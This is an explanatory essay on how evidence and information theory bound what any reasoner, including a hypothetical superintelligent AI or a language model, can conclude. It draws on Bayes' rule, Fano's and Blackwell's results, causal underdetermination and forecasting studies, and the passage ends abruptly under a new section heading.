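# How Far Knowledge Limits What an Intelligence Can Conclude

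## The question and the terms it needs

Every reasoner, whether a person, an institution or a computer program, draws conclusions from what it has observed, what others have told it and what it assumes. Philosophers and statisticians have long studied how much can be concluded from information that is limited, ambiguous or wrong. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question practical. Much of the debate about superintelligence, a machine that reasons far better than any human, concerns what such a machine could work out from the information it would have.

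Suppose a doctor must choose between two diseases with identical symptoms and has no test to tell them apart. She knows from old records of patients whose illness became clear only later that 60% of such cases were disease A. Her best policy is to diagnose A every time, which will be right 60% of the time. A more intelligent doctor could do no better, because nothing in the patients' charts distinguishes the two diseases. That 60% is the information ceiling, the best accuracy any reasoner could reach with this evidence and these assumptions, however long it thinks.

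Real medicine comes close to this. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised in *Diagnosing Flu* (2021) that influenza and COVID-19 share so many symptoms that nobody can tell for certain from symptoms alone whether a patient has flu. A laboratory test can settle the matter, but it does so by providing new evidence rather than a better way of reasoning about the symptoms.

A chess problem can be hard even though the position and the rules already fix the answer. A player who cannot find the forced mate lacks time or skill at searching through the moves, and a computer that searches faster will find it without learning anything about the world. Chess and mathematics pose closed questions, whose answers follow from what is given. The doctor's question is open, because its answer depends on facts she cannot work out from the material in front of her. Many questions are partly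 open and partly closed. To find out whether a bridge will hold, an engineer has to measure the steel and then do a long calculation.

There is also a distinction between what the evidence settles, what a given reasoner can extract from it, and what the reasoner could find out by acting. In the doctor's case, the chart settles nothing beyond the 60%. With a more informative chart, a tired doctor might fail to extract some of the evidence, such as a rash that a colleague would catch. If a laboratory is available, the doctor could address both problems by sending it a swab.

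### What goes into a conclusion

A conclusion needs evidence, a prior and computation. Evidence is whatever the reasoner has received that bears on the question, such as a thermometer reading, a patient's account or a passage in a textbook. The prior is the probability the reasoner gives each possible answer before it sees the evidence. The answers it can consider make up its hypothesis space. Computation is the work of getting from the evidence and the prior to a conclusion.

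Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, fixes how evidence and prior should combine. It is the core of Bayesian epistemology, a field that treats beliefs as matters of degree and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, asks how those degrees ought to change with the evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is:

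P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing it at all, added up over every hypothesis. The result, P(H | E), is the probability we should give the hypothesis after seeing the evidence.

Flu and COVID-19 supply the numbers for an example. In figures from Ohio State University's *Flu vs. COVID-19*, 74% of flu patients reported fever, against 14 to 19% of COVID patients. Suppose that the two diseases are equally common this week, that the patient has one or the other, and that she has a fever. With the 19% figure for COVID, the probability of flu is

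(0.74 × 0.50) / (0.74 × 0.50 + 0.19 × 0.50) = 0.37 / 0.465 ≈ 80%.

The fever raised the doctor's probability of flu from 50% to 80%. If COVID is four times as common as flu, the same fever and rule give 0.148 / 0.300, or about 49%. Two doctors can reason correctly from the same symptom and still disagree because they started with different priors.

Cough is much less useful. The philosopher James Joyce, in *Bayes' theorem* (2003), says the rule's central insight is that data confirm a hypothesis if its truth would make them probable. Strictly, the hypothesis has to make the data more probable than its rivals do. Cough occurs in 91% of flu cases but also in 61 to 81% of COVID cases, so if the two diseases start out equally likely, a cough raises the probability of flu only to between 53 and 60%. When a symptom is equally common in both diseases, its probability cancels out of the formula and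 the doctor's estimate doesn't change, which is what happened to the doctor with no test.

The calculation assumes that the patient has one disease or the other, but the CDC notes that other viruses cause similar illness. A doctor who considers only two diseases will divide all her belief between them, and no number of thermometer readings will lead her to a third unless she thinks of it.

### The argument, premise by premise

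The case for an information limit on intelligence is short:

1. What a reasoner concludes about the world depends on its evidence and its assumptions.
2. Reasoning transforms evidence and assumptions into conclusions, but adds no observations.
3. Evidence and assumptions therefore bound how accurate the conclusions can be.

The words "about the world" exclude chess and mathematics. "Accurate" has to mean accurate on average, since the doctor could guess right by luck in any one case.

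Thinking produces things the thinker did not have before, so people tend to resist the second premise. A mathematician can end the day with a theorem she lacked in the morning, but her axioms already implied it, and her work gave her access to it. The premise still allows a reasoner to be far below its bound without knowing it, in which case better reasoning can greatly raise its accuracy. The premise also covers only reasoning. A machine that runs an experiment is doing more than reasoning, and the argument does not limit what the experiment may find.

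Thought alone can change the assumptions, including the prior, by enlarging the hypothesis space. A cleverer doctor might think of a third disease that her colleague never considered, and she may then be able to conclude more from the evidence she already had. So the bound in the conclusion is firm only once someone has specified which hypotheses to consider.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) makes this kind of argument against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which an AI system rewrites itself, becomes superintelligent and destroys humanity. Benthall argues that the scenario requires the system to get rapidly better at predicting its environment by modifying itself, and he uses a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to show important limits on how much self-modification can improve prediction. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper objected that reasoning is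 more than applying Bayes' rule repeatedly. If it were only that, everyone would be equally smart apart from differences in processing speed and access to data. Reasoning also takes skill in finding good approximations for P(E | H) when data and memory are limited. In the flu example, a survey supplied that number. A physicist with a new theory has no survey and must work out what the theory predicts, which can take years. The objection doesn't refute the bound, but it implies that how much an agent can conclude within the bound still depends a good deal on its intelligence.

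### A bound somewhere, or a bound near us

The weak reading of the argument is that knowledge puts some limit on what an intelligence can conclude, which hardly anyone disputes. Most of the disagreement is about the strong reading, that this limit is close to human performance, so more intelligence would gain little.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and perhaps the best-known opponent of the strong reading, accepts the weak one. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he grants that there is a theoretical limit on what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of sensory data, but he objects that people imagine a limit of a familiar size. He gives the example of a supernova, whose power output is also bounded but far too great for a fireproof suit to withstand. He claims that three video frames of a falling apple would be enough for a superintelligence to think of general relativity. AI Impacts,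 a research group, defends the weak reading on different grounds in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. It argues that tiny uncertainties in chaotic systems grow until they swamp any prediction, which puts provable limits on some particular abilities.

The clearest statement of the strong reading comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They write that machines easily beat humans at chess because chess rewards speed, which few real tasks do. In many other areas they expect a high "irreducible error", which comes from the randomness of the events themselves, and they think humans already perform near that limit. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to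 act against their own interest.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, offers two counterexamples. Humans had levelled off at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein structure before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for years. I think the theorems would be beside the point if the dispute were only about information, because mathematics is closed and has no irreducible error for humans to be near. Proteins are a better example, because the evidence laboratories had already gathered held far more than people had managed to get out of it. A human plateau is therefore poor evidence of a limit, though the protein case doesn't show whether the same is true of elections.

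Language models have improved quickly at forecasting since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. By the time of the reply, they had passed the median public forecaster, according to Forecasting Research Institute figures cited in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. They trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%, or roughly a year of progress at recent rates. Even full parity would not refute the prediction that AI would not pull clearly ahead, because models could match the best humans either when both had reached the same limit or when the models were on their way past them.

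In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the two readings. He rejects both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. His example of a field short of data is particle physics. Physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The example still held in 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* reported that the more accurate the statistics from the Large Hadron Collider have become, the better they match the existing theory, and that physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, want a larger one.

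But Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around such bottlenecks over time, and some readers think he still concedes too much to them. One commenter in a forum discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck can't be sped up or circumvented, when AI might put many times more intellectual labour into it than civilisation has ever devoted to any topic. This is a fair question, but it is about getting new data faster and doesn't address what existing data can settle.

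An economic model illustrates how a limit can be real and still lie well above us. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, in which slow tasks hold back the rest. If machines take 30% of the research budget, making them 1% better speeds up progress by about 0.3%, and this return falls as the machines improve. His formula also covers the case where tasks combine as a harmonic mean. Extending that case to machines of unlimited ability at half the tasks makes research at most four times as fast as it would be with people alone on the same budget, which is still a large gain. This is only an analogy, because Jones measures the speed of research and not the accuracy of conclusions.

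### Four ways for information to be poor

The doctor's evidence was ambiguous. Information can also be missing, out of reach or false, and extra thinking helps with some of these problems far more than with others.

Information is missing when nothing the reasoner has received bears on the question, for example because nobody asked the patient where she had travelled. Reasoning can fill some of these gaps. A doctor who has never seen the dose of a drug for a 23-kilogram child can calculate it from the dose per kilogram, because the dose is a systematic fact, meaning one that follows from a rule. A stranger's birthday is an arbitrary fact, which no rule implies, so a reasoner must get it from a source. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) applies this point to machines that might learn far more from each example than today's do. He argues that even an enormous gain in efficiency yields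 nothing if there are no relevant data.

Ambiguous evidence fits more than one hypothesis. A good reasoner can often do better with it than a poor one by combining many weak clues that favor the same hypothesis. If the clues balance exactly, as they did for the doctor with no test, combining them doesn't help.

Other information exists, but the reasoner cannot reach it. The patient's earlier results may be in another hospital's archive, or the doctor may have read about the disease as a student but be unable to recall it. A hint or ten minutes' thought may bring the memory back, which can look to an observer as if thinking had created knowledge.

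False information is worse. If the laboratory has swapped two samples, the doctor can reason carefully from the result and still settle on the wrong disease, as confidently as if the result were correct. She can discover the error only if the report conflicts with something else she knows, such as the patient's blood group.

### How a language model gets its information

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers questions the same way. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output. The knowledge stored in the weights is called parametric knowledge. It ends at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the developer included nothing in the training data. Developers also have models practise on scored tasks, and the scores also provide information. Reed describes engineers who each spend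 a week building a practice environment to fix a single failure seen in a leading model.

After training, a model can still get information from the prompt (the text a user gives it), from web searches, and from tools such as a database or a laboratory instrument. A model doing the doctor's job might have the fever statistics from training, the patient's temperature from the prompt, this week's infection figures from a search, and the test result from the hospital's computer. The model's information environment is all of these sources, including their gaps, repetitions and errors.

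Reed argues that for most tasks, even a large amount of training text holds only descriptions, commentary and advice, with no record of the steps somebody took in doing the task. For example, he says Anthropic's model Claude can write compellingly about the board game Dominion but is not great at playing it. Programming is the main exception, because the work itself is text. Reed admits that he is partly guessing about what data the AI companies lack.

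Many models now "think" before they answer. The model writes out intermediate steps, and each step becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. This is test-time compute, the computation a model uses after training. This kind of thinking adds no observations, but the model may combine facts from the prompt, catch an arithmetic mistake, or recover something from its weights that a quick answer would have missed. Many models can also run searches while thinking, which makes it hard to tell where an improvement came from. If an answer is better after ten minutes of thinking, the improvement may come entirely from a page the model found in the third minute.

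## What a body of evidence can and cannot settle

The doctor who had no test to separate two diseases could not have told them apart by thinking faster. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication, defines this limit exactly.

### Counting in bits

The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten such answers can single out one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, because 2^10 = 1,024. A reasoner who faces those hypotheses with no evidence is therefore ten bits short of knowing. The general measure of this shortfall is entropy. If W is the state of the world that the question is about, and P(w) is the probability of each possible state w, then

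H(W) = −Σ P(w) log₂ P(w).

Mutual information is the amount by which evidence E reduces the entropy on average:

I(W;E) = H(W) − H(W|E),

where H(W|E) is the average uncertainty that remains after the reasoner has seen the evidence.

A doctor who thinks flu and COVID-19 are equally likely needs one bit of information to tell which one a patient has. At the symptom rates in the earlier flu example, checking for fever provides about 0.23 bits, and checking for a cough provides between 0.02 and 0.09, depending on how common coughs are among COVID patients.

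Now suppose the doctor takes her notes home and thinks. Her conclusion T may depend on the notes in some very complicated way, and she may even toss coins as she goes, but it depends on the patient's illness only through the notes. Mathematicians write this condition as a chain, W → E → T, and whenever it holds,

I(W;T) ≤ I(W;E).

By the data-processing inequality, a conclusion drawn only from a body of evidence carries no more information about the world than the evidence does. Suppose someone diagnoses an illness using only a patient's notes and perhaps some coin flips. Adding the diagnosis to the notes gives no more information about the illness than the notes alone, because the diagnosis came from the notes and chance. The diagnosis alone can't give more information than the two together, so it can't give more than the notes.

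The inequality depends on a full account of what went into E. The doctor's medical training has to count as part of her evidence or her prior, so remembering a textbook at midnight adds no new evidence. If she phones the laboratory at midnight, she can learn about the illness from a source other than her notes, and the information in her notes no longer limits what she can conclude.

### From bits to right answers

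Suppose a key is in one of 1,024 numbered boxes, all equally likely. A guard who knows which one can send a seeker one of 16 signals, and the seeker may then open one box. However she reasons about the signal, she ends up with a rule that assigns one box to each signal, so the rule covers at most 16 boxes. The chance that the key is in one of them is at most 16 in 1,024, or 1 in 64. Picking her rule at random doesn't help, because a mixture of rules does no better on average than the best rule in the mixture. More time to think could change which boxes she covers, but it couldn't raise her chance of finding the key above 1 in 64.

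The guard's signal carries at most four bits, but four bits can be much more useful than this signal is. Suppose the guard instead writes down a box number that is correct half the time and otherwise a random wrong number. That note also carries about four bits, but a seeker who trusts it finds the key half the time.

Fano's inequality, which bears the name of the information theorist Robert Fano, covers every such case. If there are M equally likely hypotheses and p is a reasoner's probability of error, then

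H(W|E) ≤ h(p) + p log₂(M − 1),

where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p, which is never more than one bit. A rougher version is easier to use:

p ≥ 1 − (I(W;E) + 1) / log₂ M.

With four bits about 1,024 boxes, this comes to 1 − 5/10, so nobody can be right more than half the time, whatever form the four bits take. The unreliable note reaches that bound. For the 16 signals, the bound holds but is much too loose, and simple counting gives a tighter one.

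Fano's inequality is useful because it holds however the reasoner works. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe it as perhaps the most versatile tool for proving that no algorithm can succeed at a task. One of their applications is group testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples from many people and tests the mixture. Each test is either positive or negative, so it yields at most one bit. To be sure of finding one infected person among 1,024, the laboratory needs at least ten tests, even if a superintelligence chooses the mixtures. An approximate answer is often good enough, and *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends the inequality to bound the chance that an estimate falls within a given distance of the truth.

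### When one source is better than another

A source that carries more bits is not always more useful. Suppose the guard can use his 16 signals in two ways. In the block code, each signal points to a different block of 64 boxes. In the shortlist code, each of the first 15 signals points to a different box, numbered 1 to 15, and the last means "none of these". The block code carries four bits and the shortlist code only about 0.17, yet a seeker with one try succeeds 16 times in 1,024 with either code.

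If she may open 64 boxes, the block code is far better, because it leads her to the key every time, while the shortlist code does so about 8% of the time. Now suppose that opening a wrong box loses her as much as the key is worth, and that she may choose to open none. The block code becomes useless, because any single box has only a 1-in-64 chance of holding the key. The shortlist code still helps on the rare occasions when the signal points to one box.

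The mathematician David Blackwell worked out, in papers of 1951 and 1953, when one source is at least as good as another for everybody. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives his result as three equivalent conditions on a source A and a source B:

- B is a garbling of A, meaning that someone could produce B's signals by taking A's signals and scrambling them at random, without looking at the world again.
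- Any strategy that a decision-maker can carry out with B, she can also carry out with A.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever her prior and whatever is at stake, likes A at least as much as B.

For example, a laboratory result heard over a crackling phone line is a garbling of the original result. Nobody should prefer the phone version, because anyone with the clean result could add the crackle herself. The theorem's converse is more surprising. If B is not a garbling of A, then B is better than A for some decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short proof that such a decision exists, using a geometric theorem about separating a point from a convex set.

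Many pairs of sources have no ranking. As *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out, if source A is more useful for one decision and source B for another, neither can be a garbling of the other. The block code and the shortlist code are such a pair.

Blackwell's theorem extends the data-processing inequality from amounts of information to decisions. It shows that a garbled version of some evidence is never more useful for making a decision than the evidence itself. A conclusion is a garbled version of the evidence behind it, so someone with unlimited time to think would never prefer another reasoner's conclusion to that evidence. Busy people often would, because they can't work through the evidence themselves.

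### When more of the same evidence never helps

With enough signals from the guard, the seeker would eventually find the key. On other questions, more of the same evidence doesn't help, because two or more incompatible hypotheses fit all of it equally well, a problem called underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a correlation between violent video games and aggression on the playground. The games may make children aggressive, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as neglect, may cause both.

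Two opposite causal models can fit the same observations exactly, as an invented example shows. In the first model, playing the games causes aggression. Half of all children play, and 90% of those who play become aggressive, compared with 10% of those who don't. In the second, aggression causes children to play. Half of all children are aggressive, and 90% of them take up the games, compared with 10% of the others. Both models predict that 45% of children play and are aggressive, 45% don't play and aren't aggressive, 5% play but aren't aggressive, and 5% are aggressive but don't play. Their predictions differ only about what would happen if someone intervened, for example by taking the games away.

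| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive children among those who play | 90% | 90% |
| Aggressive children if researchers make every child play | 90% | 50% |
| Children who play if researchers make every child aggressive | 50% | 90% |

An observer who watched ten million children could measure the 90% in the top row to several decimal places and still learn nothing about the direction of causation.

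Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this predicament is nearly universal. They represent a system as a structural causal model, in which a rule determines each variable's value from its causes and from chance. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they sort questions about the system into three layers: what an observer would see, what would happen if somebody intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if things had gone differently (counterfactual questions).

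Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every such model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layer above it open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also notes. Answering a question about interventions therefore takes some knowledge of interventions or of the mechanisms themselves. Bareinboim and colleagues note that neither more data nor more computing time will substitute for that knowledge.

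Observational data can make a drug look beneficial even when giving it to everyone would cause more deaths. In one example, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, whereas 40% would survive if nobody did. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients have. In another example, treatment and recovery are uncorrelated. The data fit a model in which the treatment is useless, but they also fit one in which giving it to everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%. In the second model, the patients the treatment would save never receive it.

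In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) measures in bits how much observations leave unknown about a system's causal structure. Imagine ten lamps that are always either all on or all off. One of them follows a coin toss, and each of the others copies one other lamp. There are a billion possible wirings, and all of them produce the same display, so an observer is about 30 bits short of knowing which is right. For a richer family of systems with 2m + 1 variables, Emadi proves that the missing information can reach m² bits and that the mutual information between the wiring and the observations is zero, however many observations there are. With 21 variables, that is 100 missing bits, all of which ten well-chosen experiments would supply.

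Experiments don't settle everything either. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% with a drug and 50% without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may reverse every patient's outcome, curing those who would have died and killing those who would have lived. A perfect randomised trial gives the same result in both cases. Emadi builds systems out of pairs like this one, and the results of every possible intervention on them can still leave counterfactual questions unanswered.

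Bareinboim and colleagues add that the theorem does not rule out causal inference. It applies to a reasoner with no causal assumptions, and scientists usually have some. In Emadi's framework, a reasoner who already knows which variables directly affect which can work out the effect of every intervention from the observations, provided that the chance influences are independent and every combination of values sometimes occurs. Much of this kind of knowledge is in books.

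### What a reader of text can know about causes

Language models learn mostly from text, but a great deal of that text describes interventions, so the theorem does not by itself show that they can never know what causes what. Medical journals report the results of trials, and programmers on forums describe what happened when they changed a line of code. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, remark that interventional data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper.

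Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, also call this a loophole in the theorem, but they draw a more pessimistic conclusion. A physicist might infer from measurements on mountains that higher altitude makes the air colder, while a language model can learn the same fact from an encyclopedia without measuring anything. They conjecture that models which answer causal questions correctly are reciting such facts, and will recite false ones just as readily. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that the patterns in scientific text track real causes because the people who wrote it understood them.

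"Loophole" is a little misleading, because the theorem still holds. It requires evidence about interventions, and trial reports give a reader that evidence. The objection does refute the claim that a system trained on text can learn only correlations. It is not yet clear how well reading such reports lets a system predict the effects of interventions that nobody has reported.

Lampinen and colleagues tested part of this in small artificial systems. They trained an agent to imitate an expert who experimented on five linked variables and then used the results to push one of them as high as possible. In none of the training examples did variable D affect variable E. When the agent later faced systems in which D was the main influence on E, it ran its own experiments, found the link and earned close to the maximum reward. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text,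 could also apply an experimental strategy to a new kind of case if its prompt included worked examples with explanations. So a strategy for finding causes can be learned passively, but Lampinen and colleagues stress that the agent had to be able to intervene when it was tested.

Forecasts of real trials are a harder test, because the model can't run anything. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to predict the size of each effect without web access. The studies' results first appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, about 39%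 lower than that benchmark's and 47% lower than that of always predicting no effect. A model that had learned only correlations from its reading should not be able to forecast this accurately.

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, got much worse results with older and smaller models. They used GPT-4o and four open-weight models to simulate the participants in two trials of ways to promote COVID-19 vaccination, in Ghana and Sweden. In the Swedish trial, paying one group 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. After extra training on related trials and surveys, the four open models estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Training them on a pilot sample from the trial itself brought their vaccination rates close to the real ones, but their estimates of the effects reflected chance errors in the pilot. The payment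 seemed to add 1.6 points in the pilot, and the models trained on the pilot alone estimated between 1.6 and 2.8.

GPT-4o's estimate of the Swedish payment was 4.2 points, which matches the published figure. It may have read the published figure.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Vivalt asked recent models for the effect itself and averaged over many papers. Batistoni and colleagues asked weaker models to imitate thousands of individuals and then compared the groups, in trials so noisy that a forecast of no effect did about as well as the trained models. Vivalt's results are the better guide to what a strong reader can learn from text, but they concern fairly familiar kinds of programme with many earlier trials to learn from. If nobody has disturbed or described a mechanism, a reader of text is in the same position as the observer of the ten lamps.

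### Duhem, Quine and the appeal to simplicity

Philosophers worried about underdetermination long before anyone measured it in bits. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own. A prediction also relies on assumptions about the instruments and about possible interference, so when it fails, the hypothesis or one of the assumptions must be wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and searched for an unseen planet, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to account for Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist. Explaining that orbit required a new theory, Einstein's general relativity.

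W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge. He described our beliefs as a web that touches experience only at the edges, and argued that we can keep any belief if we change enough of the others. The problem can also arise without a failed prediction. Newton's physics gives the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no observation could decide between the two.

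Many philosophers think the worry that evidence underdetermines theory is overblown. Larry Laudan complained that defenders of the thesis treat every logically possible response to the evidence as equally reasonable. He and Jarrett Leplin also argued that two theories with the same observable consequences can differ in support, for instance because one of them follows from a broader theory that other evidence supports. Norton's *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (2003) dismisses the general thesis as speculation that rests on "an impoverished account of induction". Philip Kitcher asked for an actual rival before losing any confidence in a theory.

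The most common reply is that scientists can choose the simpler theory. Quine himself thought people do this, and also prefer to change as few of their existing beliefs as possible. Carrier, in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, finds these choices instructive because the data cannot explain them. If scientists accept one of two theories that fit the data equally well, they must be relying on some value other than fit.

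Bayes' rule makes it clear what simplicity can and cannot do here. If two hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, then

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂).

A reasoner who gives simpler hypotheses a higher prior will rank the two, and may well be right to, but that ranking existed before the evidence came in. If the world does tend to be simple, this reasoner will be right more often than one without the preference, wherever the preference came from. The preference doesn't help with the video games, though, because "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" are equally simple, with the same number of parts and the same percentages.

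The philosopher Kyle Stanford points out that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the same evidence also supported a very different one that nobody had considered. The observations that favoured Newton's mechanics, for example, also fitted the theories that later replaced it. If that is typical, a more intelligent reasoner may sometimes be less certain than we are, because it can think of rival theories that we have missed.

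### How far below the ceiling?

None of these results shows how close any actual reasoner is to its ceiling. The data-processing inequality holds even for a doctor who ignores the chart and diagnoses by coin toss. The ceiling is easy to calculate in the puzzle of the boxes, because the puzzle fixes every probability. It can't be calculated for a question such as who will win an election, because nobody knows how probable each piece of evidence is under each outcome.

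We can sometimes show that a reasoner could have concluded more from its evidence by finding another that does better with the same material. Vivalt found that GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, while the older GPT-5.1 had one of 0.030 on the same questions. Both models read the same study plans, so GPT-5.1 probably missed something it could have used, although Astra may also have learned relevant facts in training. No forecaster could eliminate all of the remaining error, because each trial measured its effect on a limited sample and the published figure is partly due to chance. Where Vivalt could subtract the error due to chance, Astra's error was about 0.015. Nobody knows how much of that a better forecaster could remove using the same plans.

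## What thinking adds when no new evidence arrives

In a valid deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In the early 1950s, the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed measuring the information in a statement by the possibilities it excludes. Deduction never adds information by that measure, because a valid conclusion excludes only possibilities that the premises already exclude. Yet people plainly learn from proofs. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this mismatch the scandal of deduction.

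Suppose that in a stack of three blocks, the top one is green, the bottom one is not, and the middle one's colour is unknown. Is there a green block directly on top of one that isn't green? The answer is yes, though many people think they can't tell. If the middle block is green, it rests on the bottom block, which isn't. If the middle block isn't green, the green top block rests on it. The premises leave two possible stacks and the answer is true of both, so by Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure, someone who works it out gains no information.

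Hintikka's solution was to distinguish depth information, which takes unlimited analysis to bring out, from surface information, which a limited analysis reveals and deduction can increase. His method worked for some arguments about "all" and "some", but by his measure every argument built only from "and", "or" and "not" was still uninformative. Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in 2009 that such arguments can also be extremely hard to work out. They measured the difficulty by virtual information, their term for suppositions that the reasoner makes and later drops. The block puzzle needs one supposition, about the middle colour. Harder arguments need suppositions inside other suppositions, and the work grows quickly with the number of layers.

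### Knowing everything that follows

In 1962 Hintikka published a logic of knowledge with a related problem. In his system, a person knows a statement if it is true in every situation compatible with what she knows. She therefore knows every logical consequence of her knowledge, however remote, a property called logical omniscience. For example, anyone who knew the rules of arithmetic would also know the factors of every number.

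Bayesian reasoning is flawed as a description of real people because probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, even those a person hasn't worked out. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian theory, admitted that his theory had trouble with someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit is already fixed, so an ideal reasoner would have no doubt about it, but a sensible person who hasn't calculated it might give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%.

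Real reasoners don't know everything that follows from what they know, because consequences take time to work out. One sure way to test whether a conclusion follows from some premises is to check every combination of true and false for the basic statements in them. Ten basic statements have 1,024 combinations. A hundred have about 10^30, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need 40,000 years. Cleverer methods usually finish far sooner, but no known method avoids this kind of growth on every problem.

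### A message anyone could read in principle

Suppose a spy intercepts the number 2,790. She knows the sender used RSA, a common encryption method, with a public key made up of 3,233 and 17. The sender raised a secret number to the 17th power, divided the result by 3,233 and sent the remainder. To reverse this, the spy looks for the two prime numbers whose product is 3,233. They are 53 and 61, and from them she can calculate the private key and recover the secret number, 65. She needs no further evidence, because the public key determines the private one. A real public key with 617 digits also determines its private key, but no publicly known method could find its prime factors in a reasonable time on today's computers.

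By Shannon's measure, an encrypted message of this kind carries as much information as the original. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on who is reading. Let X be the evidence and Y the thing the reader wants to predict. V is the set of prediction rules she is able to use, each of which turns evidence into probabilities for Y. She must also be free to ignore the evidence. With the best rule available, her remaining uncertainty is

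H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y),

where f[x](y) is the probability that rule f gives to the true answer y when the evidence is x. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a reader with no evidence, and the usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Suppose a message names the day of an attack, which is equally likely to be Monday or Tuesday. A spy who can't decrypt the message gives each day a 50% chance with or without it, so its usable information for her is zero. If a colleague decrypts it for her, she can be certain of the day, and the usable information is one bit. If his decryption is faulty, so that she picks the right day 90% of the time and is 90% confident each time, the usable information is about 0.53 bits.

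That figure is an average, and evidence can make a particular prediction worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases, which is negative when a model would have predicted better without the input. The spy who is 90% confident gains about 0.85 bits each time she is right and loses about 2.3 bits each time she is wrong.

### Why the ceiling still holds

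The data-processing inequality is the theorem that a conclusion carries no more information about the world, by Shannon's measure, than the evidence behind it. Xu and colleagues write that computation can violate this inequality by creating usable information. Usable information does break the rule, since decryption raised the spy's from zero to one bit, but the theorem still holds for Shannon's measure.

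The two measures fit together neatly. Suppose the spy is at least able to state the true base rates, so that H_V(Y) = H(Y). No rule can leave her with less uncertainty than H(Y|X), so her usable information is at most the mutual information. If t(X) is the decrypted text, then

I_V(t(X)→Y) ≤ I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Decryption can give the spy no more information than the encrypted message contained. If the enemy officer who wrote the message was right about the day only 90% of the time, even a perfect decryption gives her just 0.53 bits. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly says that preparing data for a language model creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use.

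One weakness of usable information is that it limits the time a reader spends applying a rule but not the time she spends finding it (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). A rule with the private key built in would decrypt the intercepted message instantly. If V contains every fast rule, it contains that one, so the message counts as readable even though nobody can find the key.

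### Structure that a limited reasoner can find

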